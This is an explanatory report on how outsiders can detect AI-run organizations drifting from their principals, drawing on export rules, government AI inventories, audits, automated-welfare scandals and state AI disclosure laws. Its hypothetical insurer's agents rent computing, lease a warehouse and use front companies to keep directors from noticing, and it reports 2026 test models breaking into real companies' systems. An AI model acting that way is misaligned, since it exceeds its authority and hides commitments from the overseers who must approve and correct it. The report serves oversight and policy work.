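Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't legally import advanced chips could usually rent them abroad. The US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese companies such as Alibaba were therefore generally legal.

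The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, set out the new rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporting advanced chips, or transferring them abroad, now requires a license if the seller knows they will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social networks are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American.

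Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At $2 an hour per chip, that much computing costs about $13 million a year. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule still applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider can't protect itself by declining to ask.

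The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. Only some of what they must learn bears on drift:

| Question about the customer | Does the provider have to find out? | Would the answer help to detect drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Where are its headquarters and ultimate parent? | Yes | Only if a foreign party has taken control |
| Who owns or controls it, directly or through others? | Yes, as far as embargoed countries and Macau are concerned | It could connect a front company to its owner |
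| How much computing does it use across linked sites? | Yes, if it may fall under the rule | Yes, compared with its stated business |
| What is the computing for? | Mainly if the provider relies on the exemption | Yes |
| Who at the customer approved the purchase? | No | Yes, more than anything else here |

The public won't see most of the answers, because US law generally keeps export license applications confidential and providers don't publish their customer files. A regulator or a court could use the answers.

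### Where the method would and wouldn't catch drift

Suppose the second insurer's agents rent their 2,000 H100-equivalents from an American cloud company. That is more than two and a half times the rule's threshold, but the rule doesn't apply because the insurer and the data centers are American. The agents don't need a license, a signed statement about the end user, or a front company, although they may use a front company to keep the directors from noticing.

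Khan's buyers had no such option, because a centrifuge program needs parts that few factories make and few customers want. Computing is different, since thousands of ordinary companies rent it every day. Watching suppliers therefore works only when drift requires something scarce. An organization that wanted 100,000 of the newest chips would have to deal with a handful of sellers, and it would need large transformers, which can take years to arrive. An agency that secretly continued a canceled weapons program would probably need licensed materials.

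Suppliers also have less reason to look for drift. A server maker checks its customers because illegal exports can bring fines and prison sentences. No comparable law punishes a cloud company for serving an insurer whose directors don't know what their AI agents have rented.

Comparing purchases with the stated business should work better. The subsidiary that leases the insurer's warehouse has no employees. If it ordered 800 GB300s, the server maker might ask where it planned to install them, and the warehouse's electricity connection would be a good test of the answer. But if the agents rented the same computing power in the insurer's own name, the cloud company would probably ask little more than where the insurer's parent company was, and the true answer, Delaware, would satisfy it.

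## Examining a government agency: budgets, records requests and inspectors' reports

A government agency can also conceal a purchase, but its statute and budget are public, so an investigator has a better standard to compare the agency with. Agencies also make decisions that the people affected have a legal right to contest. But an agency can classify some of what it does, and several of the earlier methods don't apply because it has no share price and few lenders.

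It makes sense to start with records that are already public and leave those that depend on somebody's cooperation until later. In the United States, the order is roughly this:

| Record | Usual delay | Main gaps | What it shows about who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget justification | Appears before the year it covers | Classified programs; AI costs spread over other budget lines | What the agency told the legislature the money and staff were for |
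| Contract and spending databases | Days for most awards, 90 days for military ones | Classified and very small purchases, many subcontractors | Which office bought, from whom, and whether rivals could bid |
| AI inventory | Up to a year, sometimes longer | Defense, intelligence, most research, anything the agency withholds | Whether the agency thinks AI is the main basis for a decision |
| Records request | 20 working days by law, often months or years | Nine exemptions, including one for internal advice | Approvals and instructions, if anyone wrote them down |
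| Inspector general's or auditor's report | Often one to two years | Few programs at a time; some reports stay restricted | Who approved a system and what they knew about it |
| Court or tribunal file | Months to years | Sealed papers, unpublished rulings, settled cases | The agency's reasons for one decision |

### Budgets and contracts

In a budget justification, an agency tells Congress how it plans to divide its money and staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, used one to track staffing at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. GAO found that between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, the technology office lost 49% of its positions and the office that checks compliance with civil service rules lost 41%. The director's office grew by 79%, though that was only 23 positions.

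A shrinking staff is almost no evidence that a federal agency has drifted, because the president ordered cuts across the government. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025 and agencies hired about 127,000. At a company, it would be reasonable to ask why there were fewer people checking the work and more people around the chief executive.

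AI spending is hard to find in a budget. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to pay for an unforeseen tool with money meant for something else. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO's auditors that AI costs are difficult to track because one computing platform may serve many projects.

Contract databases are more specific. They list the buying office, the supplier and the price, and show whether suppliers competed for the contract. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which normally rules within 100 days and publishes most decisions. These decisions often explain why the agency chose the winner, whereas outsiders can rarely learn why a company chose a supplier. But contracts usually describe the result the agency wants, so they may not mention AI. For example, the IRS paid ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities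 without knowing that the company used AI to do it.

### The federal AI inventory

US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 list, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget last updated in April 2026, has 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies rated 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact, and almost half of those are at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

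Government Executive puts the growth in listed federal AI uses since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. They started from different totals because the 2024 list grew from about 1,757 uses to 2,133 after it was first published. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to more comprehensive reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A jump in entries is therefore poor evidence even of automation.

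The high-impact rating comes closest to showing who decides. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and the agency judges this for itself. Agencies listed 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but decided that they were not, often because they judged that the AI's output was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. If an official signs whatever the model recommends, the agency can still report that the official decides.

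Staff cuts may produce that situation without anyone planning it. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said the cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

Some agencies removed the high-impact label from AI uses around April 2026, when they had to make high-impact uses comply with risk rules or stop them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

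The inventory leaves out intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which told GAO in February 2026 that it had 378 AI uses. It also leaves out most research, and AI projects of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) forbids agencies from withholding a use just to avoid embarrassment, but it lets them report common commercial uses, such as writing first drafts of briefings, collectively. So an AI system that wrote every briefing a cabinet secretary read could appear as one line on a list of office tools.

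GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported any AI uses. GAO's most detailed check of a single agency is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers the IRS. The IRS had 126 active uses in June 2025, and 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Several contracted tools that help build criminal cases were missing even from the agency's internal list. A tool for spotting possible insider threats appeared on that list in June 2025, two and a half years after work on it began.

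One entry in the inventory resembled drift on a small scale. The IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had begun using it to choose whom to audit for noncompliance. All three uses were listed under the same entry, so a reader couldn't have seen the change. IRS officials argued that the goal was similar throughout, and nothing suggests that their superiors objected. The audit that found this took almost two years.

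### Records requests

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The most useful requests are for records that should exist if people are in charge, such as the signed approval for a contract or a count of how often caseworkers overruled the software. The most troublesome exemption is the one for internal advice, which often explains why officials made a decision.

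Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and processed 1,635,055, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the government's records ombudsman, OGIS, found that full-time staff handling requests at 25 large agencies fell by 16% and the backlog grew by 27%. The process was already slow in fiscal 2024, when simple requests took 44 days on average and only 12% of requests were granted in full, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

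With backlogs like these, a late answer isn't a sign of drift. A reply that no record exists is more informative, since somebody should have approved a large contract in writing, but it can also have an ordinary explanation. The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. When GAO asked why there were no earlier ones, officials couldn't say, and blamed missing documentation and staff turnover. An agency that had handed its decisions to AI might give the same answer.

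### Inspectors general

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who can demand internal records and who reports to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. These reports are often the only way for an outsider to learn what officials knew.

President Trump removed 17 inspectors general in January 2025. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued (CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*). At the end of 2025, 55% of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2026) still had neither an inspector general nor a deputy in June. In early December, Senate committees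 took up six nominees in one week, according to the blog Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026).

The average inspector general's office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). In the first half of fiscal 2026, these offices issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. Their loss of independence may matter more than the staff cuts. *Undoing Accountability* (2026), by the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that most of the replacement inspectors general have close ties to the administration, questionable independence or a history of unethical conduct. The absence of a critical report is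 therefore less reassuring than it was in 2024.

Inspectors also use AI. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the VA's inspector general uses Microsoft's Copilot to review interview transcripts and other evidence from inspections. Copilot is the most common commercial product in the federal inventory, so an inspector's tool could share the blind spots of the tool under inspection.

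### Three automated systems that broke the law

The three best-documented failures of automated government all involved systems much simpler than today's AI. Two mainly applied fixed rules, and the third combined a risk-scoring model with ordinary casework. None of these systems could have pursued a plan of its own, but the failures show how outsiders find out that an agency's automated decisions are wrong.

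Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the system spread them evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The system would count her income as A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and calculate that she owed money. She would then have to prove that she didn't, sometimes with payslips from years before.

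The Dutch tax authority accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded back everything it had paid them, sometimes over a missing signature. From 2013, it scored applications for risk with a model that used nationality as an input, and officials examined those with high scores. Many of the worst cases began with investigators' suspicions about particular childcare agencies and had little to do with the model.

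Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When an employer's records didn't match a claimant's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could treat that as proof of fraud, and the penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute.

| Case | Date | Who learned | From which document | What they learned |
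|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014 | Officials | Advice from their own lawyers | Averaging income didn't fit the law |
| | From late 2016 | Journalists | Debt letters and complaints | Many people owed nothing |
| | March 2017 | The department | A tribunal ruling | Averaging alone couldn't prove a debt |
| | April 2017 | The public | The ombudsman's report | Letters were confusing; it didn't settle whether the scheme was legal |
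| | November 2019 | The public | A court order that the government accepted | A debt based on averaging was invalid |
| Dutch benefits | From 2014 | Eva González Pérez, a lawyer | Clients' letters and incomplete files | Officials had stopped payments to hundreds of families without proper reasons |
| | March 2017 | Senior tax officials | A memo from an in-house lawyer | The authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents |
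| | August 2017 | The public | The ombudsman's report | The authority had treated the families unfairly |
| | 2018–2019 | Parliament | Press reports and ministers' answers | The problem was nationwide |
| | July 2020 | The public | The privacy regulator's report | The authority had used nationality unlawfully |
| Michigan | From 2013 | Claimants | Notices and seized tax refunds | The state had accused them of fraud |
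| | By 2015 | Lawyers and appeal judges | Case files | The agency often had no proof of intent |
| | 2016 | Legislators | State auditors' reports | The agency was handling claims badly |
| | December 2016 | The public | The agency's own review | Most of the automated findings were wrong |

The scale and the delays were as follows:

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims | About 40,000 |
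| Error rate | About 20% of early letters led to no debt; every debt based only on averaging was unlawful | No reliable overall figure | 93% of 22,427 fully automated findings |
| Time until the practice stopped | More than 4 years | At least 5 years | About 2 years |

Robodebt's two error rates differ so much because they measure different things. The 20% rate covers people who could show that they owed nothing, but a debt based on averaging alone had no legal basis even if the amount was correct.

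In all three cases, people who received letters knew something was wrong before any auditor did. They knew what they had earned, so they could check the agency's claim against facts it didn't control. Auditors choose their subjects in advance and work slowly. But in the two national cases, government lawyers had described the problem in writing years before the public saw their advice. The Australian advice came out mainly through a royal commission in 2022 and 2023, and the Dutch memo became public in late 2020.

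This order partly reflects how the cases became known. If an agency rents computing it doesn't need or favors a supplier, nobody receives a debt letter to complain about. GAO found the gaps at the IRS without many complaints.

### Software error or official policy

The software in these cases did roughly what officials had designed or bought it to do. Australia's government counted on large savings from Robodebt in its 2015 budget, and officials defended the scheme long after the tribunal ruled against it. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in early 2015, allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed a new law, a finding he rejects. The department was not following the statute, but it was giving ministers the savings they wanted.

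Much of the harm in the Dutch case did not come from drift, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court read the law as requiring full repayment even for small errors, and parliament had pressed for a hard line on fraud. The discrimination, however, was unlawful.

Michigan is the closest example of software departing from the law, because the state's fraud penalties required intent, which a mismatch in the records doesn't prove. But the agency had chosen to let the system decide and had a financial interest in the result. The fund that received the penalties grew from roughly $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. A legislator who read the state's budget figures could have asked whether fraud among unemployed people had really increased that much.

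Officials' response to a warning helps to show whether the software has gone wrong or is producing the result they want. If it has gone wrong, they have every reason to fix it. If they keep defending the result, then probably either they want it or nobody with the power to change it is reading the warnings. The second possibility is the bigger worry at an AI-run agency, where the system that made a decision might also draft the defense of it.

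### An AI tool at Veterans Affairs

In a more recent case, in early 2025, a software engineer working for DOGE wrote a program that used a language model to read the VA's contracts and mark those the agency could do without as "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and a list of more than 2,000 marked contracts, and published its findings that June. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also invented contract values, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000.

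The VA said that its staff had reviewed the contracts before canceling any. ProPublica found that the department had since canceled at least two dozen contracts on the list, though it's unclear how much the model influenced those decisions. Anyone with the list could have caught the false prices, because the real ones were in the public contract database. But the list had to come from a source with access, and the AI inventory wouldn't have helped, since it doesn't cover DOGE's projects. The tool was bad, but it served an authorized goal, because the administration openly wanted to cancel contracts.

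### What rising reversals would show

Appeals are probably the best early sign that an agency's decisions have changed. Suppose an agency denies 10,000 claims a year, 5% of them wrongly (the numbers are invented). If 5% of the people wrongly denied and 1% of those rightly denied appeal, and judges always rule correctly, there are 120 appeals and judges reverse 21% of them. If the share of wrong denials rises to 20%, there are 180 appeals and judges reverse 56%. An outsider could notice such a jump within a year if tribunals publish their results.

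A rise in reversals still wouldn't prove drift, because reversals also rise after a new law, a change in case law or staff cuts. An agency that keeps losing on the same legal point, and neither appeals nor changes its practice, is much more suspicious, because it has received an instruction and had time to obey. The Australian department did this from 2017 to 2019, but few outsiders could tell because the tribunal's decisions at that level were unpublished.

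An agency can also avoid rulings against it by giving up the cases it might lose. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt debt in court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, and the court never ruled in her case on whether income averaging was lawful. AI agents could do the same for everyone who appeals, within minutes and at little cost. Reversals would then almost disappear from the statistics, while people who didn't appeal went on paying.

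## What the law makes organizations disclose

Outsiders would have less to work out for themselves if organizations had to report how AI runs them. Three American states and the European Union now require reports about AI, but most of the requirements apply to companies that build the most powerful models. The second insurer only pays for access to such models, so it has to file almost none of these reports.

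### The laws side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are state laws that share most of their wording. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act and the SEC's rules.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom, how fast | Public? | Maximum penalty |
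|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; incidents within 15 days, internal-use summaries about every three months | Framework and model reports, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
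| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same | The same, plus who owns the developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; incidents within 72 hours | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 (ownership statement from 2027, framework and audits from 2028) | The same | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general; incidents within 72 hours | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | As in New York |
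| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models; incident reports only for those with "systemic risk", normally above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, a summary of training data, serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office; incidents "without undue delay" | Only the training summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (once those rules apply) | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Serious incidents, such as deaths | National authorities; 15 days at most, sooner for the worst cases | No | Set by each country |
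| SEC, cyber incidents | US listed companies | Material incidents | An 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material | Yes | Depends on the case |
| SEC, AI incidents | US listed companies | No specific item, only what the general rules make material | No AI deadline | If the company discloses it | Depends on the case |

The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It can be a death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, or after the developer loses control of it. It can also be harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last kind, and the closest to drift, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater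 catastrophic risk. The laws also don't count losses in share value as damage, so nobody would have to report an incident in which AI agents ruined a company's shareholders but harmed no one else.

The public will see few of the incident reports. In California, nobody can get them through a records request, and even the copies legislators receive may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). California will produce an anonymized yearly summary, with the first due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York's summaries start a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

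The published frameworks are more useful to an investigator. Each must describe the developer's internal governance and how it handles the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It can also be penalized for breaking its own framework, so the framework is a dated commitment with some legal force, which most board plans lack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's, which go to regulators. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

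Illinois's audits could add the most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them the law's most notable addition to the common template. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given real authority to the senior people responsible for them, which comes close to assessing who is in charge. But the developer can make auditors read documents on site and forbid them to take notes, and it redacts the report before publishing it. The audit also covers the section of the law on frameworks and model reports, while the duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor might never look for incidents that the developer didn't report.

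The American penalties are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. An earlier version of California's bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, which equals about an hour and a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

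Enforcement of New York's RAISE Act is only beginning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office that will receive the reports made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a small state office compare what a developer has told several governments, but it would not help the public do so.

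### Models used inside the developer

A developer may use its best model internally for months before customers see it, and the model may meanwhile write much of the company's code. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can set any reasonable schedule for this, while in New York a state office has to agree to the schedule. According to the bill analysis, California's legislators removed these assessments from the public reports and made the summaries confidential.

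A company's duties under the EU's AI Act mostly begin when it puts a model on the European market. They may not cover a model used only inside the company, unless the company needs it to provide a service to others. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined when the code came out in 2025. For each model with systemic risk, signatories give the AI Office a report that describes how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. The code also lists loss of control among the risks to assess and sets deadlines for incident reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

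Of these regimes, the EU's report on internal use comes closest to requiring a developer to disclose what work it has handed to its models. But the report covers only work on AI. A developer whose model also chose its suppliers and prepared its board's papers could complete the report fully without mentioning either.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Several AI companies' models entered real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt to conceal anything. Meta and Google confirmed incidents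 of their own, according to CNN and The Indian Express, and British government testers reported another involving Claude.

California's law was already in force, but it probably didn't require reports on Anthropic's four cases. Nobody seems to have died or been hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models hadn't deceived Anthropic. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition, so they probably wouldn't have required reports either. The position in the EU is disputed. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption covers such tests.

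The SEC's rule applies to the company that was broken into. A listed company has to report an intrusion into its own systems if the intrusion is material, and a brief one by a test model that took nothing valuable probably isn't. Private companies don't have to report intrusions to the SEC. So if the AI companies had kept quiet, some victims might have noticed an intruder and a few might have traced it, but the public would probably have learned of one or two unexplained intrusions at most. It wouldn't have learned that several leading developers had the same problem in the same summer.

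Outsiders did discover the wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, but its edit history was public. They still depend on the companies' account of what caused the break-ins and their claim that there were no others.

Disclosure can also harm the company that makes it. On December 4, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed break-ins. The Commission has good reason to investigate, but another company with a similar secret may decide to keep it. American aviation partly solves this problem through a program run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to it can usually avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. AI regulators could offer similar terms for prompt reports and keep the full penalty for incidents that someone else uncovers.

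### An ordinary company run by AI

The second insurer trains no models of its own, so the state laws don't apply to it, no matter how many decisions its agents make. The EU's high-risk list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for freight insurance. If the insurer's agents also hire people, that use is on the list, but the main reporting duties cover the hiring system, not the company's management.

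Insurance regulators in many American states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin under which insurers should keep a written program for governing their AI. Examiners may ask to see that program. The bulletin mainly covers decisions that could harm policyholders, such as pricing and claims, rather than other actions an AI agent might take, such as leasing a warehouse.

Securities law comes closer to requiring disclosure of who runs the company. A listed company must file an 8-K when its chief executive leaves, but no item on the form covers a chief executive who stays and lets a model make the decisions. Each quarter, however, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has controls to bring material information to their attention. An executive who certifies this knowing that nobody reads what the agents sign could face prosecution, but it will be hard to make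 a case against one who sincerely believes the agents' summaries.

The disclosure rules also have a gap for government agencies. New York and Illinois define the developers they cover as nongovernmental, and all three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A federal agency's annual AI inventory is still the closest thing to a report on how AI runs the agency.

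### Who may speak up

California and Illinois protect employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the new laws to the authorities, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an accountant who notices that a model is signing contracts probably doesn't. She may still have protection under older laws if she reports a violation. California's legislators removed coverage of contractors from the bill. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must also rely on general law.

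Large developers in California must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the employee who made the report each month and share reports with its officers and directors each quarter, but it must not share a report with anyone accused in it. This channel is valuable for detecting drift because the board could learn things from it that an AI-written summary omits, but it would be much less valuable if the same AI managed it.

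The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors, shareholders and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and it covers breaches of the AI Act. None of these laws protects someone merely for reporting that a company ignores its board.

The second insurer's former auditor can also report a possible securities violation to the SEC if the insurer still tells investors that an executive approves every contract above $5 million and she knows this is false. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Her report would be about the false statement, but it would also reveal the drift.

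### Proposals for new duties

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, argue that developers should treat their internal use of AI as a separate risk. They propose rules on which people and AI systems may use an internal model and for what, a board to oversee that use, and reports to selected outsiders such as governments. They worry about models that slip out of control while automating research, and about a company that quietly gains enormous power. Limiting who can read the reports protects trade secrets, but investors and journalists must then trust a regulator such as New York's, which had one full-time employee in September, to notice what matters.

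*When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports on a workshop about automated AI research. The participants disagreed widely about how far and how fast automation would go, and the report warns that new data might not settle the disagreement. It still favors better indicators, because outsiders know little about what happens inside the companies. Such indicators would help governments anticipate sudden progress, but most would measure the extent of automation rather than whether an organization has drifted from its principals. The metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed have the same weakness.

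In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers disclose new capabilities while models are still internal, and publish both the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models are safe. The published goals would be particularly useful for detecting drift, because outsiders could compare a model's conduct with them. But a model can follow its published goals while the company that uses it departs from its board's goals.

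AI disclosures in securities filings would cover ordinary companies. Ilan Strauss and colleagues proposed adding AI items to these filings in October 2025. That December, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how the board oversees it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was wary of new requirements and preferred to rely on the existing principle of materiality. He has a point, since filings are already long and much of what they contain about AI is boilerplate. But materiality hasn't worked well for AI so far. Researchers who looked for incidents in companies' filings found very few of them.

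A description of board oversight would be the easiest requirement to meet with boilerplate. The second insurer, for example, could truthfully write that its directors receive a quarterly summary.

### Six items for a report on an AI-run organization

A better report would ask for facts that someone outside the company also knows. Six items would cover most of what the second insurer's directors missed:

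| What to report | What the second insurer would have to write | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems may sign or decide without a person's approval, with money limits | Agents can sign leases and computing contracts | Counterparties |
| The number and value of commitments AI made that way, naming the largest | The six-year warehouse lease; $35 million a year for computing | Landlord, cloud provider |
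| How many proposals people reviewed, and how many they rejected | Few reviews, hardly any rejections | Suppliers who lost a deal |
| Computing owned and rented, by purpose, beside the board's budget | 2,000 H100-equivalents unrelated to claims | Cloud provider, utility |
| Companies formed and large new suppliers, with the person who approved each | Storage, Overseas and Warehouse; the new legal supplier; no names | Company registers, suppliers |
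| Who checks the AI's work, whom they report to, and each time they found it exceeding its authority | Checking staff down from 150 to 20 | Former staff, outside auditor |

The first insurer would report just as much automation on the same form, but it could name a director or executive behind each large commitment.

Disclosure should cost a large company little, because it needs most of these records to run its business. Shareholders would also want to know if the company can't find out what its agents have signed. A bakery whose AI orders flour shouldn't have to file anything, so the duty to disclose could start once a company's AI systems can commit more than, say, $10 million a year without a person's approval. That threshold would fit the problem better than one based on the number of operations used to train a model.

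Companies would object most to the fourth and fifth items, which could reveal to competitors where a company is expanding. Companies could publish totals and give the names to a regulator. The state laws already make developers describe and justify each redaction, and the same rule would suit these reports. The dollar limits on what AI may sign should stay public, because counterparties need to be able to recognize a contract that exceeds them.

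Boilerplate is harder to use in numbers than in descriptions, but a deadline can still produce useless filings. Soon after the SEC's four-day rule took effect in December 2023, companies began using the new item to report cyber incidents they hadn't found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such incidents under a different item so that investors could tell which ones mattered. An annual report with fixed questions would avoid some of this, because organizations wouldn't have to decide within days whether an event was important.

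False reports are the hardest problem, especially if AI drafts them. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuse those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. An executive who relied on a convincing summary might qualify for that exception. It would be safer to have an outside auditor start from the bank's records and look for payments that the report doesn't explain. If one payment in 100 belonged to a hidden contract, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such payment with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But an insurer makes so many claims payments that the share might be only one in 10,000, and the probability would then fall to 3%. The auditor should therefore exclude claims and sample payments to suppliers.

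Agents could also split a large contract into pieces that each fall below the reporting limit. The second item would still cover the total if the company added up the pieces honestly, and 40 contracts of $990,000 with one supplier would be hard to explain.

The directors should receive the report straight from the auditor, before the company's own systems summarize it. The directors are better placed than any outsider to recognize a warehouse they never approved.

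## Weighing the signals and deciding what to do

Until companies have to file such a report, an outsider will usually have several weak signs and no proof. The following example shows how the signs add up, using Calder, an invented listed company that administers pensions for other employers.

| | Start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 4,000 | 600 |
| Computing commitments | $12 million | $120 million |
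| Subsidiaries that outsiders can find | 8 | 38 |
| The 10-K on human review | "A specialist reviews every disputed claim" | "Our review process covers disputed claims" |

At the start, the directors told shareholders that software would take over most routine work and that computing commitments would reach about $40 million.

### Three explanations

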